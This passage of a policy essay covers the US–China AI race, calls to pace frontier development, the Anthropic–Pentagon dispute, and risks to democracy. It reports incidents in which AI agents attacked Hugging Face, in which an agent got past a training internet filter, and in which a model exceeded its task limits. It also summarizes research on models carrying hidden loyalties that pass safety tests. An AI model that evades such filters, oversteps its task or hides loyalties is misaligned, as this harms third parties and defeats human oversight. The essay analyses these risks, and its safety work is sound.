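The incident doesn't show that he is right about the outcome. OpenAI contained the agents, no one was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. Developers also learned how their methods fail before AI was capable enough to make the failure catastrophic. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. But he fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that estimate is right, developers have little time left to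 learn from harmless failures.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Advocates of the race reply to Tegmark that a lead buys time for safety, which is why Aschenbrenner wants to be able to "cash in" part of it. "Racing to the Precipice" partly supports them, because in its model a larger gap lets the leader be more careful. But a country that gains its lead by cutting corners has already run the risk it wanted to avoid. Slowing the rival with chip controls widens the gap without making the leader hurry, so the reply supports those controls better than it supports going faster.

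Amodei has been looking for some time for a way to be cautious and still win the race. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says AI companies must slow down anyway. His reasons were the breach and the pace of AI, which had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

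When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

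Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this, because some coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says none of this means stopping training or technical progress.

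*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei writes that those projects will run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if the projects avoid those risks, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

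Amodei wants a year or two, but the average American lead is about seven months, so either China would have to slow down as well or the lead would have to grow. He wants to widen it with tighter chip controls and better security. Kumari reports that he thinks this could work over the next three to five years, but the swarm he fears could arrive within one year.

The United States could slow down for longer than the length of its lead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. If China loses one month for every two that the United States gives up, a seven-month lead lasts through fourteen months of slowing.

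Many precautions would also slow a country much less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, while the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who say pacing would let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. His title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States.

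Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei assumes AI would obey the Chinese state if China won, even though he warns elsewhere in the essay that AI may escape human control. The objection isn't entirely fair, because Amodei does mention China's alignment risks. It is fairer to question his claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, which he made two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

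In an essay, Amodei accepts that pacing AI globally will require China's cooperation, but he also calls for keeping the best chips from China. Beijing's response focused on the chips. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering" and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". This matters a great deal in a trust dilemma because, although chip controls gain time by holding China back, they also make it harder to persuade China that an American offer to slow down together is sincere.

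Donald Trump also dismissed efforts to make his administration slow AI down, calling them part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

### How much the leaders have slowed down

Aschenbrenner doubted that the United States would pause in a close race. In 2026 some American companies paused, usually for weeks at a time.

For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post "Improving our alignment and security efforts".

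On 20 September one of OpenAI's agents got past the filter meant to keep it off the open internet during training, and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" that the company then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026).

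Cancelling a release costs a company sales, so this is evidence that a leader will sometimes give up an advantage. But it is weaker evidence about a race for survival. A company whose agents hack strangers may also worry about lawsuits, regulators and its customers. And a model that hasn't reached the public can still help its developer build the next one, so shelving it may not slow the race much.

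Anthropic's delay in November came closer to what Amodei had recommended. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the company postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the work isn't finished by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

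Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". It is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and a large part of the few months that separate American laboratories. But it is only about an eighth of a year, the shorter of the delays he had said could greatly reduce the risk.

Google, meanwhile, didn't slow down, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. When one company slows down and another doesn't, the country's lead over China may barely change, but the risk that somebody in the country loses control of AI barely changes either. The company that slows down also loses some of its influence over what happens next.

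This is partly why Amodei now wants Congress to require every leading AI company to wait 60 to 90 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model work on future models, with a qualified agency able to extend the period. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A 90-day wait would use almost half of a seven-month lead if it delayed the next model by the full 90 days and China didn't wait too. It would use less of the lead if people kept working on the next model in the meantime.

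Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He believes people can build AI safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why Anthropic would find out in time if it was wrong. The embedded evaluators are supposed to help, but Mowshowitz says the laboratories haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Without that access, outsiders have to rely on a company to notice that its AI is out of control, and in July OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

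## Whether the winning democracies would stay free

Even AI that reliably obeyed the American government would leave Americans at the mercy of whoever gave it orders. At present, a president who wanted to rule without elections would need many people's help, and any of them could refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. One of his commanders later testified that Yoon told him to drag the lawmakers out. Many soldiers held back, citizens blocked the gates, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

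Yoon was an elected president, but robots built to obey him would probably have cleared the building. AI could also replace the officials who draft orders, search records and decide whom to investigate. Some of these officials now resign or talk to journalists when they see something illegal.

Governments also need people to work and pay taxes. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by this economic dependence, and that democracy's implicit social contract may stop working without it.

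### How a small group could seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a handful of people, or even one, could overthrow an established democracy. The most direct way is for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. He could present each step as a way to save money or keep up with China, and he might not plan a coup until he no longer needed anyone's consent.

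Someone inside an AI company could instead give its models a secret loyalty. The models would pass every safety test and later, once the armed forces had installed them, follow their hidden master's orders. If those models helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and engineers who joined the company later might never know about it.

Exclusive access to the best AI is dangerous. The head of a leading project might have the equivalent of millions of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers for months before anyone else had anything comparable. During a fast intelligence explosion, that might be long enough for the project's head to become stronger than the state.

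Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and to let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. They want several groups to have access to the most capable systems, so that a legislature, for example, could use AI as good as the president's. They also want armed forces to buy from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model could control only some of their machines.

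These safeguards conflict with parts of the plan for winning. Aschenbrenner expects the laboratories to merge, which would leave the armed forces with a single supplier. Moving a few hundred researchers to a secret site would make it harder for China to steal their work, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to notice a plot among them.

A commenter on the report adds that a human coup would make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust their AI with enough power to defeat the state, and they couldn't bring in many people to watch over it. If so, a country that allowed a few people to command its AI would be more likely to lose control of it altogether.

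The report describes a kind of coup that more capable AI would allow, and nobody has staged one yet. No army has enough robots to do without soldiers, so legislatures still have time to decide which jobs must stay with people, though they would have to act while the machines still looked like ordinary equipment.

### Whether democracy depends on human labour

Voters could also lose power gradually, without a coup, as their work lost its value. Ben Garfinkel, who studies the politics of AI, considers this possibility in his 2021 essay "Is Democracy a Fad?". States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only the last two hundred. Other trends have lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece. Garfinkel concludes that the historical record alone gives little reason for optimism about democracy's future.

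To explain why democracy spread when it did, he borrows Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that industrialization gave the rich less reason to fear democracy and made it more dangerous for them to resist. In farming societies the rich owned land, and they feared that poor voters would divide it up. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Owners also profit from educated workers, so they benefit from taxes that pay for schools. Resistance became more dangerous because people who had moved to the cities could riot more easily, and governments that needed mass armies had to worry about conscripts who refused to fight.

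Full automation would reverse most of this. Nobody would profit from educating people whose work machines could do more cheaply, and strikes would achieve nothing. Most people might live on welfare while a few lived on their investments. The poor would then have more reason to demand a large share of that wealth, and the rich more reason to keep them from voting for it.

Garfinkel first thought there was an 80 percent chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies a thousand years from now. He later lowered this to 65 percent and admitted that he had mostly made the number up. The estimate assumes that people still exist and largely govern themselves. A 10 percent chance of permanent decline in each century would also give about 65 percent over a thousand years.

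One reader of the essay objected that people lived in fairly equal bands of hunter-gatherers for far longer than they have lived in states, which makes dictatorship look like the exception. Archaeologists disagree about how equal those bands were. Another reader pointed out that established democracies are more likely to last than new ones, because their parties, courts and armies have grown used to elections. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and the money hasn't made its government less answerable to voters. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work, so Norway is weak evidence about an economy that doesn't need workers.

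Garfinkel also sees ways automation could help. If everyone became vastly richer, the rich would lose little by sharing, and machines that counted votes and enforced the law might be harder to corrupt than people.

Victory could remove one of democracy's supports. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that democracy arose from competition between nations and owed little to moral enlightenment. If he is right, rulers shared power partly because a country with educated, willing citizens was stronger than its neighbours. An "eternal 1991" would end that competition, but it might also make people safer from their own governments, which often use foreign threats to justify repression. During the Second World War, for example, the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them US citizens. It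 is hard to know which effect would be larger, since no democracy has ever governed without either rivals or a need for its people's labour.

### Amodei's red lines

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first and democracies that are competitive in AI come second, ahead of other autocracies with large datacentres and AI companies. His plan would arm the governments he considers the second most serious threat, because he thinks there is no other way to defeat autocracies. But he warns that AI tools need only a few people to operate them, which could let those people get around the safeguards that stop armies and spies from turning on their own citizens. He adds that some democracies are already letting these safeguards erode.

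Amodei would let democracies use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He regards mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home as completely illegitimate. He finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main worry about the weapons is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

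Existing law might not stop a government from crossing the first of these lines. Amodei thinks the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation on every street corner. Until now the recordings would have been nearly useless because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out which citizens were disloyal. He would support new laws against such surveillance, or even a constitutional amendment.

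Amodei also worries that private wealth could overwhelm elections. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2 percent of American national income, which would be roughly $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion in January 2026, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. Amodei also thinks AI companies have become reluctant to criticize the government because the two increasingly need each other.

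### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A month after Amodei published the essay, his company, Anthropic, came into conflict with the American government over its limits on the use of its model Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic later told a court that it had then dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar "any lawful use" terms into all the department's AI contracts.

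The two bans didn't quite match Amodei's essay, which had treated autonomous weapons as a difficult case. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports his explanation that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons. That objection could disappear as models improve, but his objection to mass surveillance would not.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department didn't want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or build weapons that operated without human involvement. The department objected to letting a company decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and Amodei himself lists AI companies among the threats. Amodei replied that the military should make operational decisions, and that his two exceptions covered only broad areas of use. The Pentagon's position is weak because it relies on the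 word "lawful", and American law permits a good deal of surveillance that AI would make far more intrusive.

On 27 February Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The government also forbade defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She calls the record that the government submitted to justify this "slim".

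Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled them unlawful in August, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.

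Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law. Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law Lin considered covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The second law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't let the government blacklist a contractor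 for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the administration opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

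The majority's reading of the law makes the safeguards in *AI-enabled coups* risky for companies to adopt. A company that trained its model to refuse to help with a coup would be preventing the model from performing certain tasks. A defence secretary who wanted that refusal removed could then call the company a supply chain risk, even if its motives were good. Congress could fix this by requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders, so that companies no longer had to negotiate for such refusals.

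The dispute also showed how little a single company can do to limit the Pentagon's use of AI. Within hours of Trump's announcement, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, though it allowed all lawful uses. If those limits prove weaker than Anthropic's, the Pentagon will have avoided Anthropic's limits by switching to a competitor.

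American checks on the government still worked to some extent. Anthropic criticized the president's policy in public, sued him, won one of its two cases and stayed in business, none of which a Chinese company could have done. But the courts took six months to strike down even the first designation, and the same appeals court had refused in April to suspend the second. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court, which weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an armed conflict. Judges often defer to the government in wartime. If officials convinced them that a race with China would decide the world's future, judges might defer for as long as the race continued.

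### How free the likely members are now

A coalition meant to keep the world free would depend mainly on the United States, where freedom has recently declined. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, scores countries from 0 to 1 on whether their elections are free and whether courts, legislatures and individual rights limit the government. Its *Democracy Report 2026* shows that the American score fell by about a quarter in a single year. V-Dem now classes the United States as an electoral democracy, which holds real elections but limits its government less reliably than a liberal democracy does. The country had been in the liberal category for more than fifty years.

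Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, found a much smaller change. In *Freedom in the World 2026* it lowered the United States from 84 to 81, which is still "Free". A year earlier it had given the Netherlands 97, Japan 96, Taiwan 94 and Britain 92. South Korea scored 81 after Yoon's attempt at martial law. India, which would add far more people to the coalition, scored 63, and V-Dem has classed it as an autocracy with elections since 2017. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both members of Pax Silica, scored 25 and 18.

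Both organisations rely heavily on expert judgment, which may be influenced by the tone of the news. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng instead used things that can be counted, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. Researchers at V-Dem replied that a modern strongman can keep holding elections while he takes over the courts and television, so counting election defeats may not reveal the damage until late. They also found no evidence that their experts had become more pessimistic.

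Individual scores can also be odd. Garfinkel notes that the United States had a lower democracy score in Polity, an older set of ratings, in recent years than in 1845, when it had millions of slaves and no women could vote. V-Dem's and Freedom House's scores both fell, but V-Dem's drop was large and Freedom House's was small, which is a reason not to take either number too literally.

Ordinary backsliding is often reversible. Poland's ruling party weakened the courts and took over public broadcasting after 2015, but it lost its majority in the 2023 election and left office. A government with AI surveillance and robot police might be able to prevent such a transfer of power. None of the indices measures this risk, because they record how free a country is today.

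The coalition's average level of freedom would also be misleading. The Netherlands could remain one of the freest countries in the world, but it couldn't restrain an American government that controlled most of the coalition's AI.

### What locking in freedom could mean

Even if the members stayed free and had the technical means to make some arrangement permanent, they would still have to decide which one, since a free society can change its mind about almost anything.

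The winning democracies could permanently lock in particular policies. The United States tried a mild form of this when it banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919, and it needed another amendment to end the ban in 1933. If a machine had enforced the ban forever, Americans could not have repealed it. In 1850, even the most democratic countries would have locked in laws that kept women from voting. Aschenbrenner's point about correcting mistakes is a strong argument against locking in policies.

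The winning democracies could fix only the rules for changing policies, such as regular elections, free speech and a procedure for passing laws, rather than the policies themselves. Later generations could then reverse nearly any decision. But the rules can be mistaken too. The US Constitution originally had state legislatures choose senators, and voters didn't gain the right to elect them directly until an amendment in 1913. An amendment still needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so the 13 smallest, with less than 5 percent of the population, can block one. Nobody designing a permanent constitution today could be sure of avoiding similar mistakes.

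The coalition might also leave policies and rules open, and forbid only actions that take away later generations' ability to choose. People could replace parliaments with randomly chosen assemblies, or invent something better, as long as their successors could reverse the change.

These approaches differ on whether a majority could end elections, for example if 70 percent of voters, after a fair campaign, chose to hand power permanently to a ruler they admired. If the coalition had fixed particular policies, the vote's validity would depend on whether elections were among them. If it had fixed the rules, the vote would be invalid, but if it had let people amend the rules, as most constitutions do, voters could legally abolish elections. A ban on closing options would also invalidate the vote, though it might let voters suspend elections for ten years if elections were certain to resume.

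There is a good argument for overruling this majority. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill wrote that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting him choose. The majority would be giving away its own freedom and also that of the 30 percent who voted no and of everyone born later. Boix, in a chapter on AI and democracy, explains that democracy is possible only when voters accept that they may lose. They accept it partly because they might win next time. A vote to end future votes would take away that part of the losers' reason to accept the result.

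Germany wrote a similar principle into its 1949 constitution, which forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy. The ban was a response to March 1933, when the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The police had already arrested many of the Communist deputies, and stormtroopers were in the building during the vote. But the constitution's last article lets the German people freely adopt a different constitution, so even this ban may not be permanent.

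Someone would have to enforce the rule and could make terrible mistakes. In Algeria, Islamists won the first round of a parliamentary election in December 1991. The army cancelled the second round, and its defenders said the Islamists would never have held another election. Nobody can know whether that was true. Algerians came under military rule instead, and a civil war followed that killed perhaps 100,000 people or more.

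A permanent guardian of elections would need to be stronger than any government, including the one voters had just chosen. An AI that enforced a constitution might be incorruptible, but it could still misjudge which changes would close people's options. If the people could switch it off, a majority that wanted to end elections could do so too, but if they couldn't, nobody could correct its mistakes, and Aschenbrenner's own argument would count against it. A coalition could reduce this danger by limiting the guardian to a very narrow task, such as ensuring that elections take place.

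The coalition would also have to act as guardian inside its member states. If Portugal's voters chose a dictator, it would have to overrule them, even though Amodei promises each member full authority over its own affairs.

It might be better to make dictatorship easier to escape. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a free country has a 2 percent chance in each generation of giving up elections, and a dictatorship has a 20 percent chance of losing power to a new democracy. In the long run, the country would be free for 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or about 91 percent, of generations. If robot police cut the chance of escape to 0.5 percent, it would be free for only 20 percent of generations. To get back to 91 percent by protecting elections alone, the country would have to cut its chance of giving them up from 2 percent to 0.05 percent. A law reserving police and military work for people would help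 preserve the chance of escape without a permanent guardian, although a later majority could repeal it.

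## Whether the alternatives to winning are worse

Even if victorious democracies might not stay free, trying to win could still be the best policy if every alternative is worse. If democracies don't win, China might take the lead, the two sides might hold each other in check, or they might agree on limits before either could dominate.

### A Chinese lead

The best evidence of how the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI is what it did with much weaker technology in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. From about 2017, police there used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app for its 2019 report "China's Algorithms of Repression" and found that the system flagged people as suspicious for behaviour such as avoiding their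 neighbours or using too much electricity. According to documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and arrested another 706.

The software mostly produced lists, and people had to act on them. Some refused. Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, released more than 7,000 detainees without permission, and the Party prosecuted him, as the *New York Times* reported from leaked Party papers in 2019. A perfectly obedient AI would not have released them. But the camps continued, and the 1989 massacre in Beijing went ahead even though Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into the city, because the Party found others who would obey. AI would therefore remove a check on the Party's power that was already weak.

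Chinese citizens can't vote the Party out. In 2018 the national legislature abolished the two-term limit for presidents by 2,958 votes to two, which allows Xi Jinping to stay in office for life.

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan looked at how totalitarian regimes have ended. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and China changed after Stalin and Mao died because the new leaders no longer believed in governing as those two had. Caplan thinks a totalitarian state could last much longer if it kept its future leaders loyal. It would have to shield them from foreign ideas, though, and so would risk "falling dangerously behind" its freer rivals, as he puts it in an extract he posted on Econlib (2005).

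AI might free a dictatorship from this dilemma by letting it get its science from machines while keeping its officials ignorant of the outside world. If it then conquered its rivals, it could no longer fall behind them or be threatened by a foreign army. This is the strongest argument that a Chinese victory would be disastrous, because such a victory would remove everything that ended the earlier regimes.

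But the disaster depends on China dominating the world, and a Chinese lead might not go that far. Nuclear weapons would protect whichever country was behind in AI from the other. American companies could copy Chinese models, as Chinese companies now copy theirs. Advocates who think a seven-month lead would let China dominate the world should explain why a seven-month lead hasn't already let the United States do so. They could answer in part that China has more industry.

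An authoritarian lead that fell short of domination could still be very bad. Taiwan's 23 million people might lose their democracy, and dictators elsewhere could buy better surveillance tools. But free countries would remain, and they could try to catch up.

Much of the harm from AI within China doesn't depend on who is ahead, so winning the race wouldn't by itself prevent it. The police were running their surveillance platform in Xinjiang years before ChatGPT existed. The Communist Party only needs AI good enough to watch 1.4 billion people, and it may soon have that even if the best models are always American.

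### What Beijing wants

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, argues that Americans were describing a race with China to superintelligence when there was little evidence that the Chinese government was in one. He fears that if American leaders keep saying the winner will rule the world, Chinese leaders may decide they have to race too. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the American characters press on for fear of losing "catastrophically" to China. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the scenario as "speculative science fiction".

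China's published plans partly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, said it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. It sets targets for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but no date for superintelligence.

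Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek has said from the start that it is trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards artificial superintelligence. The Party's Politburo also said in April 2023 that China should take the development of AGI seriously. The government is now focused on factories, but it could change course quickly once Chinese companies showed it what was possible.

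China's chip purchases are better evidence of what it expects than its speeches are. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 chips. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". A government that expected the next year or two to decide the world's future would probably buy every good chip it could get. Beijing may be holding back because it fears that Washington will cut off the supply again or tamper with the chips, but even then it is behaving as if it expects a long rivalry.

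It is harder to judge whether China would want to control the world if it could. Rush Doshi argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that the Party has a strategy for displacing the United States, first in Asia and then globally. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan read thousands of Chinese articles and speeches for "What Does China Want?" (2025) and concluded that Beijing's aims were limited and mostly concerned Taiwan, China's borders and its economic relations. Public statements can't settle this, since a government that wanted world domination would have good reason to hide it. Countries also tend to want more when they can get more. Xi is 73, so the intentions that matter most may be those of a successor who hasn't been chosen yet.

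All this makes permanent Chinese rule over the world look less likely than advocates suggest, though still possible. Caplan estimated a broader risk, giving a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He repeated the figure on Econlib (2008) and admitted it was partly guesswork. In the chapter, he lowers it to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country is left.

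Those numbers give democracies a reason to avoid defeat, but not to seek total victory. Caplan's greatest political fear is world government of any kind, including one that well-meaning people create to deal with other catastrophes. He thinks a world with several independent countries is far safer than one in which the right side has won.

### Deterrence by sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how such a world might stay stable. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The three oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think China would notice it and respond. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction,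 and they think it already describes the great powers' situation.

A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It might then covertly corrupt a training run, leaving the rival unsure whether it had been attacked. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the datacentre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building. Since each side knows the other could do this, neither should think a bid for dominance worth starting. To keep a crisis under control, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build datacentres far from cities. They also want states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to keep competing economically, so they aren't asking anyone to stop developing AI.

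Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on what it thinks is happening inside a rival's computers. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney emphasize this difference in "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work" (2025). Nobody has agreed which project would count as a bid for dominance, and an advance in algorithms might be invisible from outside. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that a threat can deter even when nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. That is true, but the same uncertainty also causes false alarms.

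Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 2 percent chance of making a real bid for dominance in any three months. Spies detect 90 percent of real bids, but when there is no bid, they mistake ordinary work for one 5 percent of the time. Only about 27 percent of their alarms would be real. A government that acted on every alarm would usually attack an ordinary project in a nuclear-armed country.

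Sabotage may also achieve less than its planners hope. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger programme and hid it better. If AI laboratories reacted the same way, sabotage would make the next attempt at superintelligence harder to detect. A state might have to repeat its attacks every year or so, and each attack would risk starting a war.

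MAIM is still a useful warning to anyone who hopes to win quietly, because China could try to stop an American project even without a reliable way to do so. Wang himself has become more worried about where the race leads. Now Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, governments have reason to stop such a project in any country, including their own.

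### A divided world

A stable balance of power would protect dictatorships as well as democracies, which is why Amodei fears a world of rival autocratic blocs. The people of a repressive bloc couldn't hope for liberation from outside, because an attack might start a nuclear war.

Caplan's dilemma gives some reason for hope, since in the past closed societies fell behind open ones and their leaders noticed. Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms partly because the Soviet economy lagged behind the West's. But a dictatorship whose AI was as good as everybody else's might never fall behind, so its leaders would have less reason to reform. How much a balance of power protects freedom therefore depends on whether an economy run largely by AI still needs people who can think and speak for themselves, which nobody knows yet.

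For democracies, though, a balance of power has a large advantage over losing, because some free countries would survive and refugees could reach them. It also has an advantage over winning, because a free country that became repressive would still face outside pressure, which a sole world power would not. People who value an open future should prefer a divided world to a gamble between a good world government and a terrible one, unless they are confident of the odds.

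A divided world wouldn't by itself stop either side from building AI it couldn't control. It would need some agreement for that.

### Tool AI and joint projects

Max Tegmark thinks countries can get most of what they want from AI without building AGI. In his essay attacking the entente strategy, he recommended *tool AI*, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals. His colleague Anthony Aguirre made the boundary more precise in "Keep the Future Human" (2025), arguing that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very capable but does only one thing, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives.

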